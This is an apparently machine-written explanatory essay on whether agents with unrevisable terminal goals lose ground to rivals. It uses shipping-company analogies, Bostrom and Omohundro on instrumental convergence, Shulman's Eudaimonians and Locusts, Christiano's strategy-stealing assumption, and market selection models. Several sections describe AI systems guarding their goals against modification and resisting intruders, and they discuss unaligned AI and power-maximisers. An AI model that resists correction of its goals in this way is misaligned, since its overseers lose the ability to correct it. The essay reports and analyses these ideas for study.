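# Whether fixed terminal goals cost adaptability in competition

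## The question and the terms it needs

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. People, firms, states and artificial intelligence (AI) systems all compete for resources. They all adapt their methods to circumstances, and some also change their terminal goals. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether an agent that will never change its terminal goals must lose ground to rivals that can. This is partly because people discuss quite different goals as if they were the same.

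Suppose three shipping companies compete for the same cargo, and each company's charter contains a clause from its founder that nobody can ever amend. The first company's clause requires its profits to go to hospitals eventually, the second's forbids its ships to carry arms, and the third's requires its ships to be wooden.

The clauses are equally permanent, but they restrict different things. The hospital company's charter restricts only the final spending, so the company can do anything that an ordinary shipping company does. It can buy steel ships, arm their crews, undercut its rivals and reinvest all its profit in the fleet for a century. This reinvestment depends on the word "eventually". If the company had to pay out its profits every December, it would have nothing to reinvest and would grow more slowly than its rivals. The unarmed company's charter restricts its conduct. This costs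 nothing on safe routes, but where there are pirates the company must pay more for insurance, sail the long way round or lose ships. The founder of the wooden-ship company presumably wanted good ships at a time when good ships were wooden, but he wrote that means into the charter as an end. When rivals turn to steel, his company cannot follow, even though steel would serve everything he originally cared about.

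### Goals, means and constraints

Some writers call a terminal goal a final goal. An instrumental goal is one an agent has only because it helps to reach a terminal goal, as a shipping company wants fuel. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that an intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of a better route to what it wants, but has a reason to protect its terminal goals. For example, an agent that wants hospitals to have money will probably get more money to them if it still wants this in twenty years, so changing that goal is normally a loss by the standard of the goal it has now.

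Bostrom allowed for four situations in which an agent might change a terminal goal on purpose. Potential partners who can see the agent's goals may refuse to deal with it until it sincerely wants to keep its bargains. Others may have preferences about the agent's goals that it has reason to satisfy or frustrate. The agent may itself want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. Finally, storing and processing part of a goal may take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth.

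A fixed goal is stricter than this. It is a terminal goal that neither the agent nor its successors will revise, whatever they learn or could gain by revising it. A successor is any later version, copy, heir or replacement to which the agent passes its resources. An agent with a fixed goal therefore does not revise it even in Bostrom's four situations, although in at least two of them (the suspicious partners and the storage costs) a revision might have served the original goal well.

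It is not always obvious which goals are terminal. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased a series of conversations in which the economist Robin Hanson pressed this point. According to Hanson, people do not know whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. If he is right, anyone who tries to fix a goal permanently risks fixing a means by mistake, as the founder with the wooden ships did. The mistake would be hard to notice while the means still worked, because pursuing the means would lead to the same conduct as pursuing the end.

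The ban on arms is a side constraint, a rule that forbids certain conduct whatever its results. The company may not mount a gun even if one gun would save the whole fleet. Bostrom discussed a similar case in a footnote about an agent whose values require it to give up some line of technology, but he had in mind an agent with no serious rivals. That agent can give up the technology without being overtaken, while the unarmed company loses the cargo it cannot safely carry to a competitor.

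### Selection

Selection is the process by which some types come to hold a larger share of resources because they grow or survive better. Even small differences in growth can greatly change those shares if they last. If two fleets start at the same size and one grows 5% a year while the other grows 4%, the slower fleet has about 28% of the ships after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. This happens even though the slower fleet grows every year and nobody attacks it.

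Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the spread of farming as a historical case. Farmers got more food than foragers from the same land, so their societies were larger and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if they could. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Both dying out and taking up farming increased the farmers' share of the population, but only the groups that took up farming adapted. An agent with a fixed goal cannot adapt by changing that goal, at least where the goal is at stake, and fixing the goal does not protect the agent from being replaced.

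Selection can act on goals as well as methods. Beren (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that human values are far from arbitrary and evolved under Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until its resources barely support it. This argument is about where goals come from and does not address what happens to an agent that stops its existing goals from changing.

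Selection also does not always have time to work. Assadi notes that many practices that look like competitive handicaps are widespread today, and suggests that technology has been changing too fast for any one set of practices to displace the rest. He also describes conditions that could limit competition: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or weapons and geography that favour defenders so strongly that a community can ignore its rivals. Under any of these conditions, a goal that puts its holder at a disadvantage may last indefinitely, so the question about fixed goals matters only where none of them holds.

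### The cost of content and the cost of fixity

Comparing the wooden-ship company with an ordinary one mixes two costs, so if the wooden-ship company goes bankrupt, that does not by itself show that fixed goals are a handicap. The cost of content is the competitive loss from what a goal asks for or forbids. The cost of fixity is the loss from being unable to revise the goal, or from the effort of keeping it unchanged, such as vetting new managers or paying lawyers to defend the charter. Isolating the cost of fixity requires comparing two agents with the same goal, only one of which can revise it.

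Suppose the wooden-ship company has a twin with the same clause in its charter, except that the twin's directors can repeal it by a vote. The two do equally well while wood is the best material. Then steel arrives, and the twin repeals its clause after some delay. Suppose that after thirty years an ordinary company has 100 ships, the twin has 90, and the company that could not repeal its clause has 20. Of the 80 ships separating the ordinary company from the unamendable one, 10 were lost to the clause's content, since the twin also lost that many while it kept to wood, and 70 were lost to its fixity. The hospital company's twin would gain no cargo by dropping the hospitals, so both would have about 100 ships, less whatever the unamendable company spends on guarding its clause.

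The power to revise a goal helps an agent only if the agent would use it. Suppose the twin's directors love wooden ships for their own sake. By Bostrom's argument, they will vote to keep the clause, and their company will also finish with 20 ships. The whole gap of 80 then counts as a cost of content and the cost of fixity is zero, although the unamendable company has not changed. A comparison between a fixed agent and a revisable one therefore has to specify what would trigger a revision, such as a deliberate choice, outside pressure or error.

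An agent can lose a useful adaptation in several ways. Its goal may forbid the adaptation, as the ban on arms rules out guns. The goal may also permit an adaptation that the agent never considers. Shipwrights at a company that has built in wood for generations know timber, and they may not think of changes in engines or cargo handling that the charter would have allowed. Or the agent may adopt the adaptation late, because it must first check that the change leaves the goal intact. If the hospital company's lawyers need two years to check that a merger will not weaken the hospitals' claim, a rival may buy the other firm first.

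Only the outright prohibition can be identified from the goal alone. Failures of attention and delays depend on the agent's limits, and an agent with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power would have neither. Real agents are bounded agents, meaning that their knowledge, memory or computing power is limited. An argument that fixed goals don't reduce a perfect reasoner's adaptability may therefore not hold for a firm or for an AI system that people can build.

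### Two measures of losing

The answer also depends on what counts as losing. One measure is the share of resources held by the agent's lineage, meaning the agent and its successors, whatever they now value. The other is the amount of resources that ends up serving the original goal. The two usually rise and fall together for an agent whose goal never changes, but an agent that wins by abandoning its goal gains resources for its lineage that don't serve the original goal.

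Suppose, for example, that the fleets that grew at 4% and 5% both began as hospital companies, and that the faster one gained its extra percentage point by repealing the hospital clause and promising the money to its managers. After a century it has 72% of the ships, so it has won by the measure of lineage. But the hospitals receive money only from the slower company's 28%, so the slower company has done better by the measure of the original goal. It would still be ahead on that measure after five centuries, when its share would be below 1%. But if a large rival can ruin a small one, a company whose share shrinks far enough will eventually deliver nothing to hospitals either.

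Bostrom gave a reason to take the measure of the original goal seriously for software. Programs may be able to copy themselves, exchange memories and rebuild their own abilities, so it may make more sense to identify an agent by its final values than by its body or personality. On that view, an agent has not quite survived if its successors want something else, however rich they are. Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace divided along much the same line in conversations that Lantz paraphrased. Hanson preferred a future in which humanity's descendants spread across the galaxies, even with values that would seem very strange today. Grace replied that one might gain plenty of resources for descendants so altered that one would see no value in them. They could accept the same forecast and still disagree about how good the outcome would be. Someone predicting which agents will control most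 resources needs the measure of lineage, while an agent deciding whether to give up its goal will care about the measure of the original goal.

### Three answers

One answer is that fixed goals are a handicap. Circumstances change in ways no founder foresees, so an agent that can revise everything, including its goals, will eventually find an advantage that an agent with a fixed goal must refuse, overlook or take up late. The wooden ships are an example.

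Others hold that fixity makes no difference, because a terminal goal determines only what an agent finally does with its resources, and the agent can acquire them by any method that works, as the hospital company does. A strong version of this view is the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with other values can copy whatever strategy wins influence for one set of values. The hard case for this assumption is competition with a power-maximiser (some writers say "locust"), an agent that values growth and resources for their own sake and so never has to stop growing to use its resources for something else.

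A fixed goal may also be an advantage, because others can rely on it. Suppose several ports refuse entry to armed merchant ships and distrust any company that might arm its crews next year. They may open their harbours to the company whose charter permanently bans arms. The ban is a commitment, which means binding oneself to future conduct in a way that others can see and believe. The twin with an amendable charter also sails unarmed, but the ports may still refuse it entry because its directors could vote for guns tomorrow. In that case the cost of fixity is negative. The ban can still lose the company ships in pirate waters, so the same clause may have both a cost of content and a gain from fixity.

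### How the question arose

Much of the debate goes back to Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009), which argued that people in rich societies live in a brief period when they can keep "non-adaptive values", values that do not help their holders to survive and multiply. Hanson did not expect this to last, because an income that doubled every century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. He also argued that groups that have many children, such as the Hutterites, will outgrow the economy unless strong central controls prevent it, so most distant descendants will live near subsistence and competition will have removed non-adaptive values. An obvious reply is that a patient agent with such values can grow as fast as anyone and spend on them later. Hanson went on to write about how values evolve, and in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) he conceded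 that he had thought too little about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. People have never been able to keep their goals fixed for very long, because they die and their successors disagree with them, but Assadi points out that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people) need not age, could use error correction to preserve complex values, and might return to an earlier saved state if its goals drifted. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by such systems and the first immortal beings among the developments that are fairly likely within present lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects.

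## The argument that fixed goals leave strategy free

Several writers have argued that most terminal goals, like the hospital company's, restrict only how an agent finally spends its resources. Whatever an agent wants, it can usually get more of it with more money, energy, material and time. An agent that sees this will gather resources before it spends them. While gathering, it has the same reasons as any other capable agent to build good ships, learn quickly and defend what it owns, so agents with very different goals will act alike until the spending begins. If that is right, an agent can fix its terminal goal without giving up any method of competing.

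### Why agents with different goals act alike

The central claim, which Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples were survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal can have uses for many resources. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences around the planet, or computers to work out how best to use it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, provided that doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

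Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An agent could want only to count the grains of sand on one island and still be excellent at finance and engineering. If he is right, we can't assume that an agent with a strange and permanent goal will reason badly and lose as a result.

Rivals may push agents further towards the same conduct. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles without ever improving its position by its own standards, and a rival that notices can profit from it. Omohundro argued that economic competition and natural selection both put agents with such inconsistencies at a disadvantage.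 Agents under this pressure increasingly behave as if they were maximising a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it.

This pressure pushes agents toward consistent preferences, whatever those preferences are for. A rival cannot exploit an agent in this way merely because the agent wants something odd or has wanted the same thing for a thousand years. Bostrom also thought the pressure had limits. An agent that never bets, or never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

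The argument does not cover every goal. More steel does not help an agent whose only goal is never to lie, and an agent that wants hospitals this year cannot spend a century building ships first. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion is also mainly about an agent with no serious rivals. Competitors of similar power may already have taken everything within reach, and he wrote that strategic considerations complicate the matter in ways nobody yet fully understood. Two companies may want the same cargo without being equally able to win it, so convergence on the same resources does not alone show that goals make no difference to who wins.

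### Why such an agent protects its goal

An agent that reasons in this way will change its methods freely and guard its goal. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do both unless their designers counteract the tendency. He considered a system that can rewrite its own software. If it improves the way it learns, it will perform better for the rest of its existence, but if it slightly alters its goals by mistake, it may act against its current goals for just as long. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to write its goals down explicitly so that later versions can use them to guide their own changes. Otherwise, an error or an arsonist's tampering might lead an agent that loves books to burn them.

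*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone tried to make the robot value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. It would also keep several copies of its important data in different places, check them for errors, and defend itself against intruders and manipulators. But the robot could still play checkers. If checkers tournaments paid prize money and the money bought more time for chess, the robot would enter them, practise hard and perhaps win. It would resist only being made to want checkers for its own sake. A rival that did want checkers for its own sake would have no advantage in the games.

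Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. A system's goal might be to keep its stored utility function at zero for as long as possible, which it could achieve only by overwriting the function. He considered this too obscure to matter much. He also mentioned agents that change their goals to make a threat believable, a case that concerns bargaining.

This explains why a capable agent would keep its goal, but the agent judges any change by the goal it already has. The chess robot keeps its goal because changing it would mean less chess, and it would do so even if a robot with a different goal were gathering computers faster. To show that the chess robot doesn't fall behind, one has to estimate how much its goal hinders it in competition.

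### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The researcher Carl Shulman made such an estimate in a blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (17 September 2012, according to the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*). He imagined two civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich and happy lives. The Locusts are power-maximisers that want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves from the material they find and send the copies onwards.

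Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians need not fall behind by stopping to create happy people, because they can postpone doing so. They can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant places they can get to, and only then create welfare. In the meantime, the only extra thing their probes must carry is an instruction to create welfare later.

He then estimated how much this instruction would slow a probe. Any such probe needs an AI to run it, a large store of astronomical observations for navigation, and the technical knowledge to build more probes, which together might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add one part in a billion to that. Storage is only a small part of a probe that also needs engines, factories and protection against collisions, so the instruction might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. In the time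 the Locusts took to travel 10,000,000,000 light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99. Chance differences, such as the spacing of stars or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

These numbers are guesses, but the conclusion does not need them to be accurate. If Shulman had underestimated the slowdown by a factor of a million, the Eudaimonians would still be only 10,000 light-years behind after ten billion. The result also holds outside space travel. If one fleet grew at 5% a year and another grew at a rate lower by one part in a trillion, the slower fleet would take more than ten trillion years to fall to half the size of the faster one. Shulman accepted that with unlimited room to expand, even his tiny penalty would eventually be decisive. A goal that an agent can defer may therefore put it at a real disadvantage, but one too small to decide any contest of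 finite length.

The burden also comes from the goal's content rather than its fixity. A Eudaimonian civilisation that could revise its goal would still have to carry an instruction for as long as it kept that goal. Shulman noted that the probes could carry either a full description of what to create or an order to obey later messages that follow behind the frontier. A full description settles the goal before launch, while an order to obey later messages leaves it open for billions of years. Neither would noticeably slow the probes, so in this case fixing the goal makes almost no difference to the race. Fixing the goal does require some further effort to keep the instruction free of copying errors, though Shulman expected digital error correction to make that effort small.

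In the comments below the post, one commenter, apparently Hanson, agreed that a civilisation could win a large share of the remaining resources if it first competed as aggressively as its rivals and used only the places that had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race, but said this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

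This answer seems right about probes, if their builders can specify what they want. It is less reassuring about firms and governments, whose managers and voters change and usually want something before the end of the century. Losses from spending along the way can be large, depending on how strongly the goal favors early results over later ones. The builders must be patient too, since they decide what instruction goes into the probe. Another commenter doubted that anyone would add a goal that brought the builders no benefit. Shulman replied that launching the first probes would take a huge collective effort, and that people would not support a plan to fill the universe with Locusts. If so, a goal that seems to hinder the probe may help to get it built.

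### The strategy-stealing assumption

Shulman's case covers a single contest and a single kind of burden. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general claim in 2019 and named it after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any move and then follow the same plan, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof relies only on the fact that any plan open to one player is open to the other, so neither has to learn the plan by watching the other or copy the other's moves.

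Christiano considered a world where people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want, controls the other 1%. His strategy-stealing assumption says that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Christiano specified flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

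He derives a prediction from the assumption using a symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, there are 100 equal players, counting the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, no player has an edge, so each can expect about 1% of the final influence. People can then expect about 99% in total, the share they started with. The same reasoning works for any starting shares, as long as the players are dividing a fixed total. Taylor's formal results hold only under special conditions of this kind, and real competitors can destroy what they are competing for.

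The assumption is plausible for ordinary ways of gaining resources. An AI that works for people can make the same investments as one that does not, though the money goes into a different account. Likewise, the hospital company can copy a rival's routes and prices. Copying is harder when a strategy depends on how many firms share the company's values. A company that gives its business to such firms gains more when there are many of them, so a majority can copy the practice from a minority but not the other way round.

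Christiano's version assumes that flexible influence is as easy to gain as influence for a particular purpose. If so, an agent loses nothing in competition by leaving its goal open. An agent that has already fixed its goal loses nothing either, provided the goal concerns only how the influence is finally used. The assumption therefore gives no reason to prefer a fixed goal to an open one.

Some readers objected that copying comes too late. One of them imagined two equally fast gunfighters, one of whom plans to copy the other's strategy. By the time he sees that the strategy is to shoot first, he has lost. But the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy was available to him from the start, as it was in the mathematical proof. He could have shot first if he had thought of it. The objection does succeed if one gunfighter refuses on principle to shoot first, because his values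 then rule out the strategy, however fast he is.

### Planning for an owner who has not decided

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in the comments on Christiano's essay. An unaligned AI would plan directly for some distant goal, while the AI that Christiano hoped to build would serve its users' short-term preferences and leave them able to correct it. Dai asked why that AI would acquire a resource if its users failed to see that it would matter later. He compared this with playing chess against a program far better than any human. A player may know that the program is gaining the better position but be unable to stop it, except by handing every move to a program of his own that plays to win.

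Christiano replied that the helpful AI would search for good plans with a method as powerful as its rival's, rather than study the rival's plans and imitate them. He also meant short-term preferences to include more than an order to start a car company. A user might ask the AI to make money while keeping the user in control of it, or to gain influence that the user could direct later. Users who understood that other agents were collecting more useful resources would want their own AI to collect them too. At worst, he thought, the AI could look for a plan that would help with many long-term goals.

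Dai was not satisfied, because the rival would be planning for one definite goal rather than for influence in general. Christiano agreed that this was the issue. The assumption is that a good plan for a particular end can become an equally good plan for gaining flexible influence, and he had no proof of this.

Their disagreement has an implication for fixed goals that neither of them pursued. The difficulty Dai raises exists because the users have not settled what they want and must stay involved while they find out. An agent with a known, fixed goal avoids this problem because it can plan for the goal directly, as its rival does. If Dai is right, leaving a goal open is a disadvantage that fixing it would remove. But the gain might not be worth having, since people who settled their goals in a hurry to make planning easier could repeat the mistake of the founder with the wooden ships.

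### Goals that are harder to compete for

Christiano's essay then listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Most of them depend on what an agent wants rather than on whether its goals are fixed. He thought the most important was that some goals may be harder to give to an AI than others. If engineers could build very capable AI systems but could only make them want paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. Institutions may have a similar bias, because a large organisation can more easily pursue a target it can measure.

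Other goals also create a vulnerability through their content, by tying an agent to something fragile. An AI that wants people to flourish has to keep them alive, so a rival that cares only about paperclips can threaten it with a plague, and the first AI cannot make the same threat in return. Christiano thought that in an extreme case people could go into some kind of storage until the danger had passed. He did not expect that to be necessary, and most people would hate being stored.

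A related case supports the opposite conclusion. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, a rival can turn the AI to its own ends by changing that person's mind, without harming the person and without any fault in the AI's programming. Christiano suggested that people could protect themselves by cutting off most contact with others, though many would find that too great a sacrifice. A fixed goal that did not depend on anyone's current opinion would remove this weakness.

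Persuasion can also favour some goals over others. If a simple ideology wins converts more easily than a subtle one, its holders can grow in a way that others cannot copy. Christiano thought this might matter well before powerful AI systems exist. Simple goals may also be easier to combine. Agents that can write down exactly what they want could agree on a compromise and act as one, while people who are still making up their minds would have to design institutions to share power in the meantime. The content of a subtle goal therefore puts its holders at a disadvantage, and being undecided adds a further one.

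An agent may also have an advantage because it has less to lose. If it does not care whether the world survives, it can use dangerous technologies that more careful agents avoid. It can also threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, even if it started with 1%, and the agents with the other 99% have no use for the same threat. Christiano did not think that recklessness alone would change much, since anyone who wanted to cause extinction could probably do it more easily on purpose than by accident. He was less sure about threats. In both cases, the careful agents' disadvantage again comes from the content of their goals, because they value something that their rival does not.

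After going through his list, Christiano concluded that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough that people can act as if it were and then look for exceptions. Some readers took the same list as good evidence that the assumption is mostly false. He and these readers disagreed mainly about how often the cases would arise and how much each would matter, and less about the cases themselves. Christiano also pointed out that a majority does not have to copy what a minority does. If 99% of the owners in a port dislike piracy, they can stop the pirates without taking it up themselves. This is a good reply where the majority can act together, but it does not help a single company with a small share of the trade.

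### Methods that an agent's values rule out

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tested the assumption further in a July 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition. He first distinguished the values that direct work from the people or machines that do it. Parents who hire a guard for their children do not have to be good at fighting, and people might likewise hold their own against AI systems by having AI systems work for them. Carlsmith supposed that this was possible and that engineers could make an AI pursue any goal they liked, then asked whether some goals would still be at a disadvantage.

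He set aside competition that leaves everyone worse off. Two hospital companies might each buy gunboats because the other has them, and both would have less to spend on hospitals. Both would prefer to stop, so an agreement could help them if they could trust each other to keep it. This kind of waste is consistent with the strategy-stealing assumption, since neither company gains on the other. The assumption fails only when one side has a method that the other cannot or will not use.

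Side constraints are the clearest example of values that limit strategy. An agent that will not lie, cheat or steal may lose to one that will. Carlsmith traced the assumption that strategy is left free to people who think mainly in terms of results and imagine competing with a paperclip-maker that differs from them only in what it builds at the end. Someone with firm rules about conduct would compete differently from the start. The unarmed shipping company in pirate waters was limited in this way, and if it refuses guns on principle, its loss results from the content of its values.

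If the founder had instead adopted the ban only because the gunpowder of his day often blew up the ship, the ban would be a means written in as an end, like the wooden hulls. The ships lost to pirates after safer powder came into use would then be a cost of fixity. An observer who saw only the ban and the losses could not tell which kind of cost the losses were.

An agent can also judge a winning method bad without having a rule against it. Carlsmith's examples were methods that involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. If the hospital company's founder cared about sick and injured people everywhere, and the cheapest ships often maimed their crews, the company would weigh those injuries against the patients it could treat with the extra money. It might use the ships if they earned enough to treat ten patients for every sailor hurt, but it would refuse if they hurt more people than the money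 could treat. A rival that did not care about injuries would use the ships in both cases, while a side constraint would stop the hospital company from using them in either. Without that constraint, the company falls behind only when the ships do more harm than the extra money could remedy.

It is hard to judge how often this happens. Carlsmith noted that people sometimes take comfort from the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years or so, but he thought this was a small sample of the ways a society could organise itself. Dai had suggested that a rival might choose a cruel method precisely so that kinder competitors could not copy it, though Christiano was not sure this was possible. In either case, the loss comes from the content of the goal, since the hospital company would not choose to give up its concern for the injured.

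Carlsmith also mentioned agents that win because they do not stop to think. Such an agent might use the dangerous ships without ever counting the injuries, though the count would horrify it. A more careful rival loses time by checking. This delay comes from the agent's limited capacity to think, so it would also affect a company with an amendable charter. It is a disadvantage of fixed goals only to the extent that the checking is meant to keep a goal from changing. An agent that does not care whether its successors share its goal can skip that checking.

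### Rivals that burn what others save

Carlsmith worried most about the power-maximiser. A paperclip-maker wants galaxies to turn into paperclips, so it will be reluctant to waste them. A power-maximiser might reach a new galaxy and burn nearly all of it to get to the next one perhaps 1% faster. The paperclip-maker and the Eudaimonians could agree with each other not to do this, but neither could make such an agreement with the power-maximiser, because it does not regard the burning as a loss.

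Shulman had already given part of the answer. The Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as this increased the total they could use in the end. Suppose two agents can each expect to reach 100 galaxies, and burning one galaxy brings the burner two that its rival would otherwise have reached. Both agents will burn, and the power-maximiser gains no advantage. If burning one galaxy brings in only half a galaxy, a power-maximiser that burns ten will reach 105 and leave 95 for the Eudaimonians. The Eudaimonians could get back to 100 by burning ten in reply, but they would have only 90 left to use, so they do better by accepting the 95.

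So the Eudaimonians fall behind, though not by much in this example, because of the content of their goal. They want to use what they win. The example also suggests that the gap will open late in a contest. Early on, a small lead may bring in a great deal later, so burning is worthwhile for both sides and they behave alike. Near the end there is little left to win, and only the power-maximiser goes on burning. The outcome is much worse for the Eudaimonians if a rival with slightly more territory can conquer the rest. They would then have to match its weapons at every stage, and could not bargain their way out of the arms race.

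In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that he had made his case easier by choosing the rival. Some possible sets of values are bound to compete better than one's own. The assumption that rivals have no such advantage is more believable when limited to those an agent will actually meet. Many of them will have rules, attachments and weaknesses of their own, and a competitor that also refuses to lie gains no advantage from the agent's honesty. The argument then depends on whether power-maximisers will appear in significant numbers.

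Carlsmith thought selection might gradually produce agents that value growth for its own sake. An agent that begins to value growth a little in this way may gain a small advantage over one that does not, and its successors may come to value growth more. This is the only point in the argument where being unable to revise a goal is clearly a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a shipping company's charter reserves its profits for hospitals. If the directors slowly forget the hospitals and come to care only about the size of the fleet, their company may end up with more ships than one that keeps to the same charter. Measured by the success of the lineage, the fixed charter is a disadvantage, although only the company that keeps to it still reserves its money for hospitals.

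## Economic models of which preferences survive

Directors who forget the hospitals gain on a faithful rival only if forgetting changes what they do with the company's money. Even then, the size of the gain depends largely on whether their spending differs once or every year. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and each earns 5% a year. If one spends 1% of its wealth once, it holds 49.7% of the total from then on. If it spends 1% every year, it falls behind much as the fleet growing at 4% did, and holds about 27% after 100 years and 0.7% after 500. The rate of return doesn't affect these shares because it multiplies both fortunes equally.

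A large expense that ends is therefore easier to survive than a small one that continues. An owner that started with half of all wealth and gave away half of its holdings once would still keep a third of the total permanently, provided it then grew as fast as its rivals. An owner can therefore stay competitive either by deferring its goal or by making a single early payment towards it. But an owner whose charter requires it to spend 1% of its wealth every year will eventually hold almost none of the total if a rival spends less.

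### How markets select among traders

Economists have long made a similar argument about firms, which Lawrence Blume and David Easley review in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which happen to act like profit maximisers will prosper and expand, whatever their managers are thinking, while the others lose resources. Armen Alchian had made the weaker claim in 1950 that a firm need only do better than its actual competitors to survive. On Alchian's view, spending 1% a year is harmless among rivals that spend 2%.

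Blume and Easley modelled the argument mathematically in 1992. According to Sandroni's summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), they showed that if all agents follow the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next period eventually own everything. Such an agent dislikes halving its wealth as much as it likes doubling it, so it never risks ruin. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even odds. The logarithmic agent stakes a fifth of its wealth on heads at each toss, and its wealth typically grows by about 2% a toss. An agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything each time. After ten tosses, its expected wealth is about six times its starting wealth, but there is a 99.4% chance that it has nothing.

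Attitude to risk appears decisive in that result, but the agents all save the same share of their wealth. The conclusion changed when later models let traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that patience and the accuracy of beliefs alone determine who survives in any Pareto-optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Markets reach such an allocation when they are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event. The proof also requires that the economy's total resources stay within a fixed limit.

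### The survival index

In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley gave each trader a score, the survival index:

s = log β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.98 values a benefit next year at 98% of the same benefit now. The term I measures how wrong her beliefs are, as their relative entropy from the truth. To calculate it, one divides each outcome's true probability by the probability she gives it, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results using the true probabilities. It is zero if she is right and positive if she is wrong. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning her consumption falls towards zero.

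Suppose two traders bet once a year on a fair coin. Anna has a discount factor of 0.98 and knows that the coin is fair, so her index is log 0.98, or −0.020. Bella is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, but believes that heads has a probability of 0.6. Her index is −0.030, of which −0.010 comes from impatience and −0.020 from her mistaken belief. Because her index is lower than Anna's, her share of their wealth shrinks toward zero in the long run.

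The reason is easiest to see if both have logarithmic preferences. Anna then spends 2% of her wealth each year and Bella spends 1%. Each divides the rest between heads and tails according to the probabilities she believes. Bella puts 60% of her stake on heads and Anna puts 50%, so Bella gains 20% relative to Anna when the coin lands heads and loses 20% when it lands tails. After one head and one tail, Bella is 4% behind, and her lower spending makes up only about 2% over those two years.

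Luck can hide this for a long time. If they start equally rich, Bella has about a 31% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and about 13% after 500. Her chance falls to about 1% only after about 2,000 tosses.

Bella would have survived a smaller mistake. If she had believed that heads had a probability of 0.55, her index would have been −0.015, and she would have driven out Anna despite Anna's correct beliefs. If Bella learns from the tosses, she will discover that the coin is fair, her index will rise to −0.010, and she will win more easily. Learning cannot help Anna, because her beliefs are already correct and her only weakness is impatience.

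Blume and Easley report that traders who learn the truth generally displace those who don't. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses this framework to compare two families of learning methods, and again an agent with lower relative entropy than everyone else ends up with all the wealth.

The index does not depend on attitude to risk because resources are limited. In a Pareto-optimal allocation, if one trader has a lower index than another, the value of an extra unit of consumption to her must grow without limit relative to its value to the other trader. He can never consume more than the whole economy produces, so an extra unit always keeps some value for him. Her consumption must therefore shrink towards zero. Her attitude to risk may affect how quickly this happens, but it cannot prevent it.

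### What a fixed taste costs

The theorem does not depend on what the traders ultimately want. Bella's index is the same whether she spends her money on hats or hospitals. She has to adapt her beliefs, but she can keep the same tastes forever. The exception is a preference about timing. If Anna permanently prefers to have things early, she will vanish from any market that contains an equally well-informed and more patient trader.

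Every trader in these models has fixed preferences, including the winner, so the models compare one fixed preference with another and don't show that Anna loses because she can't change. Like the directors who love wooden ships, she would not change her preference even if she could, because by her present discount factor she already saves exactly the right amount. Her loss therefore comes from what she prefers rather than from her inability to change it, unless someone else, such as a creditor, could have made her save more.

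Vanishing may not be a failure by Anna's own standard. She bought the stream of consumption she liked best among those she could afford, and she enjoyed most of it early. A founder who wanted hospitals built in the distant future would be worse off if his directors shared Anna's taste for spending early, because they would use up the money before then.

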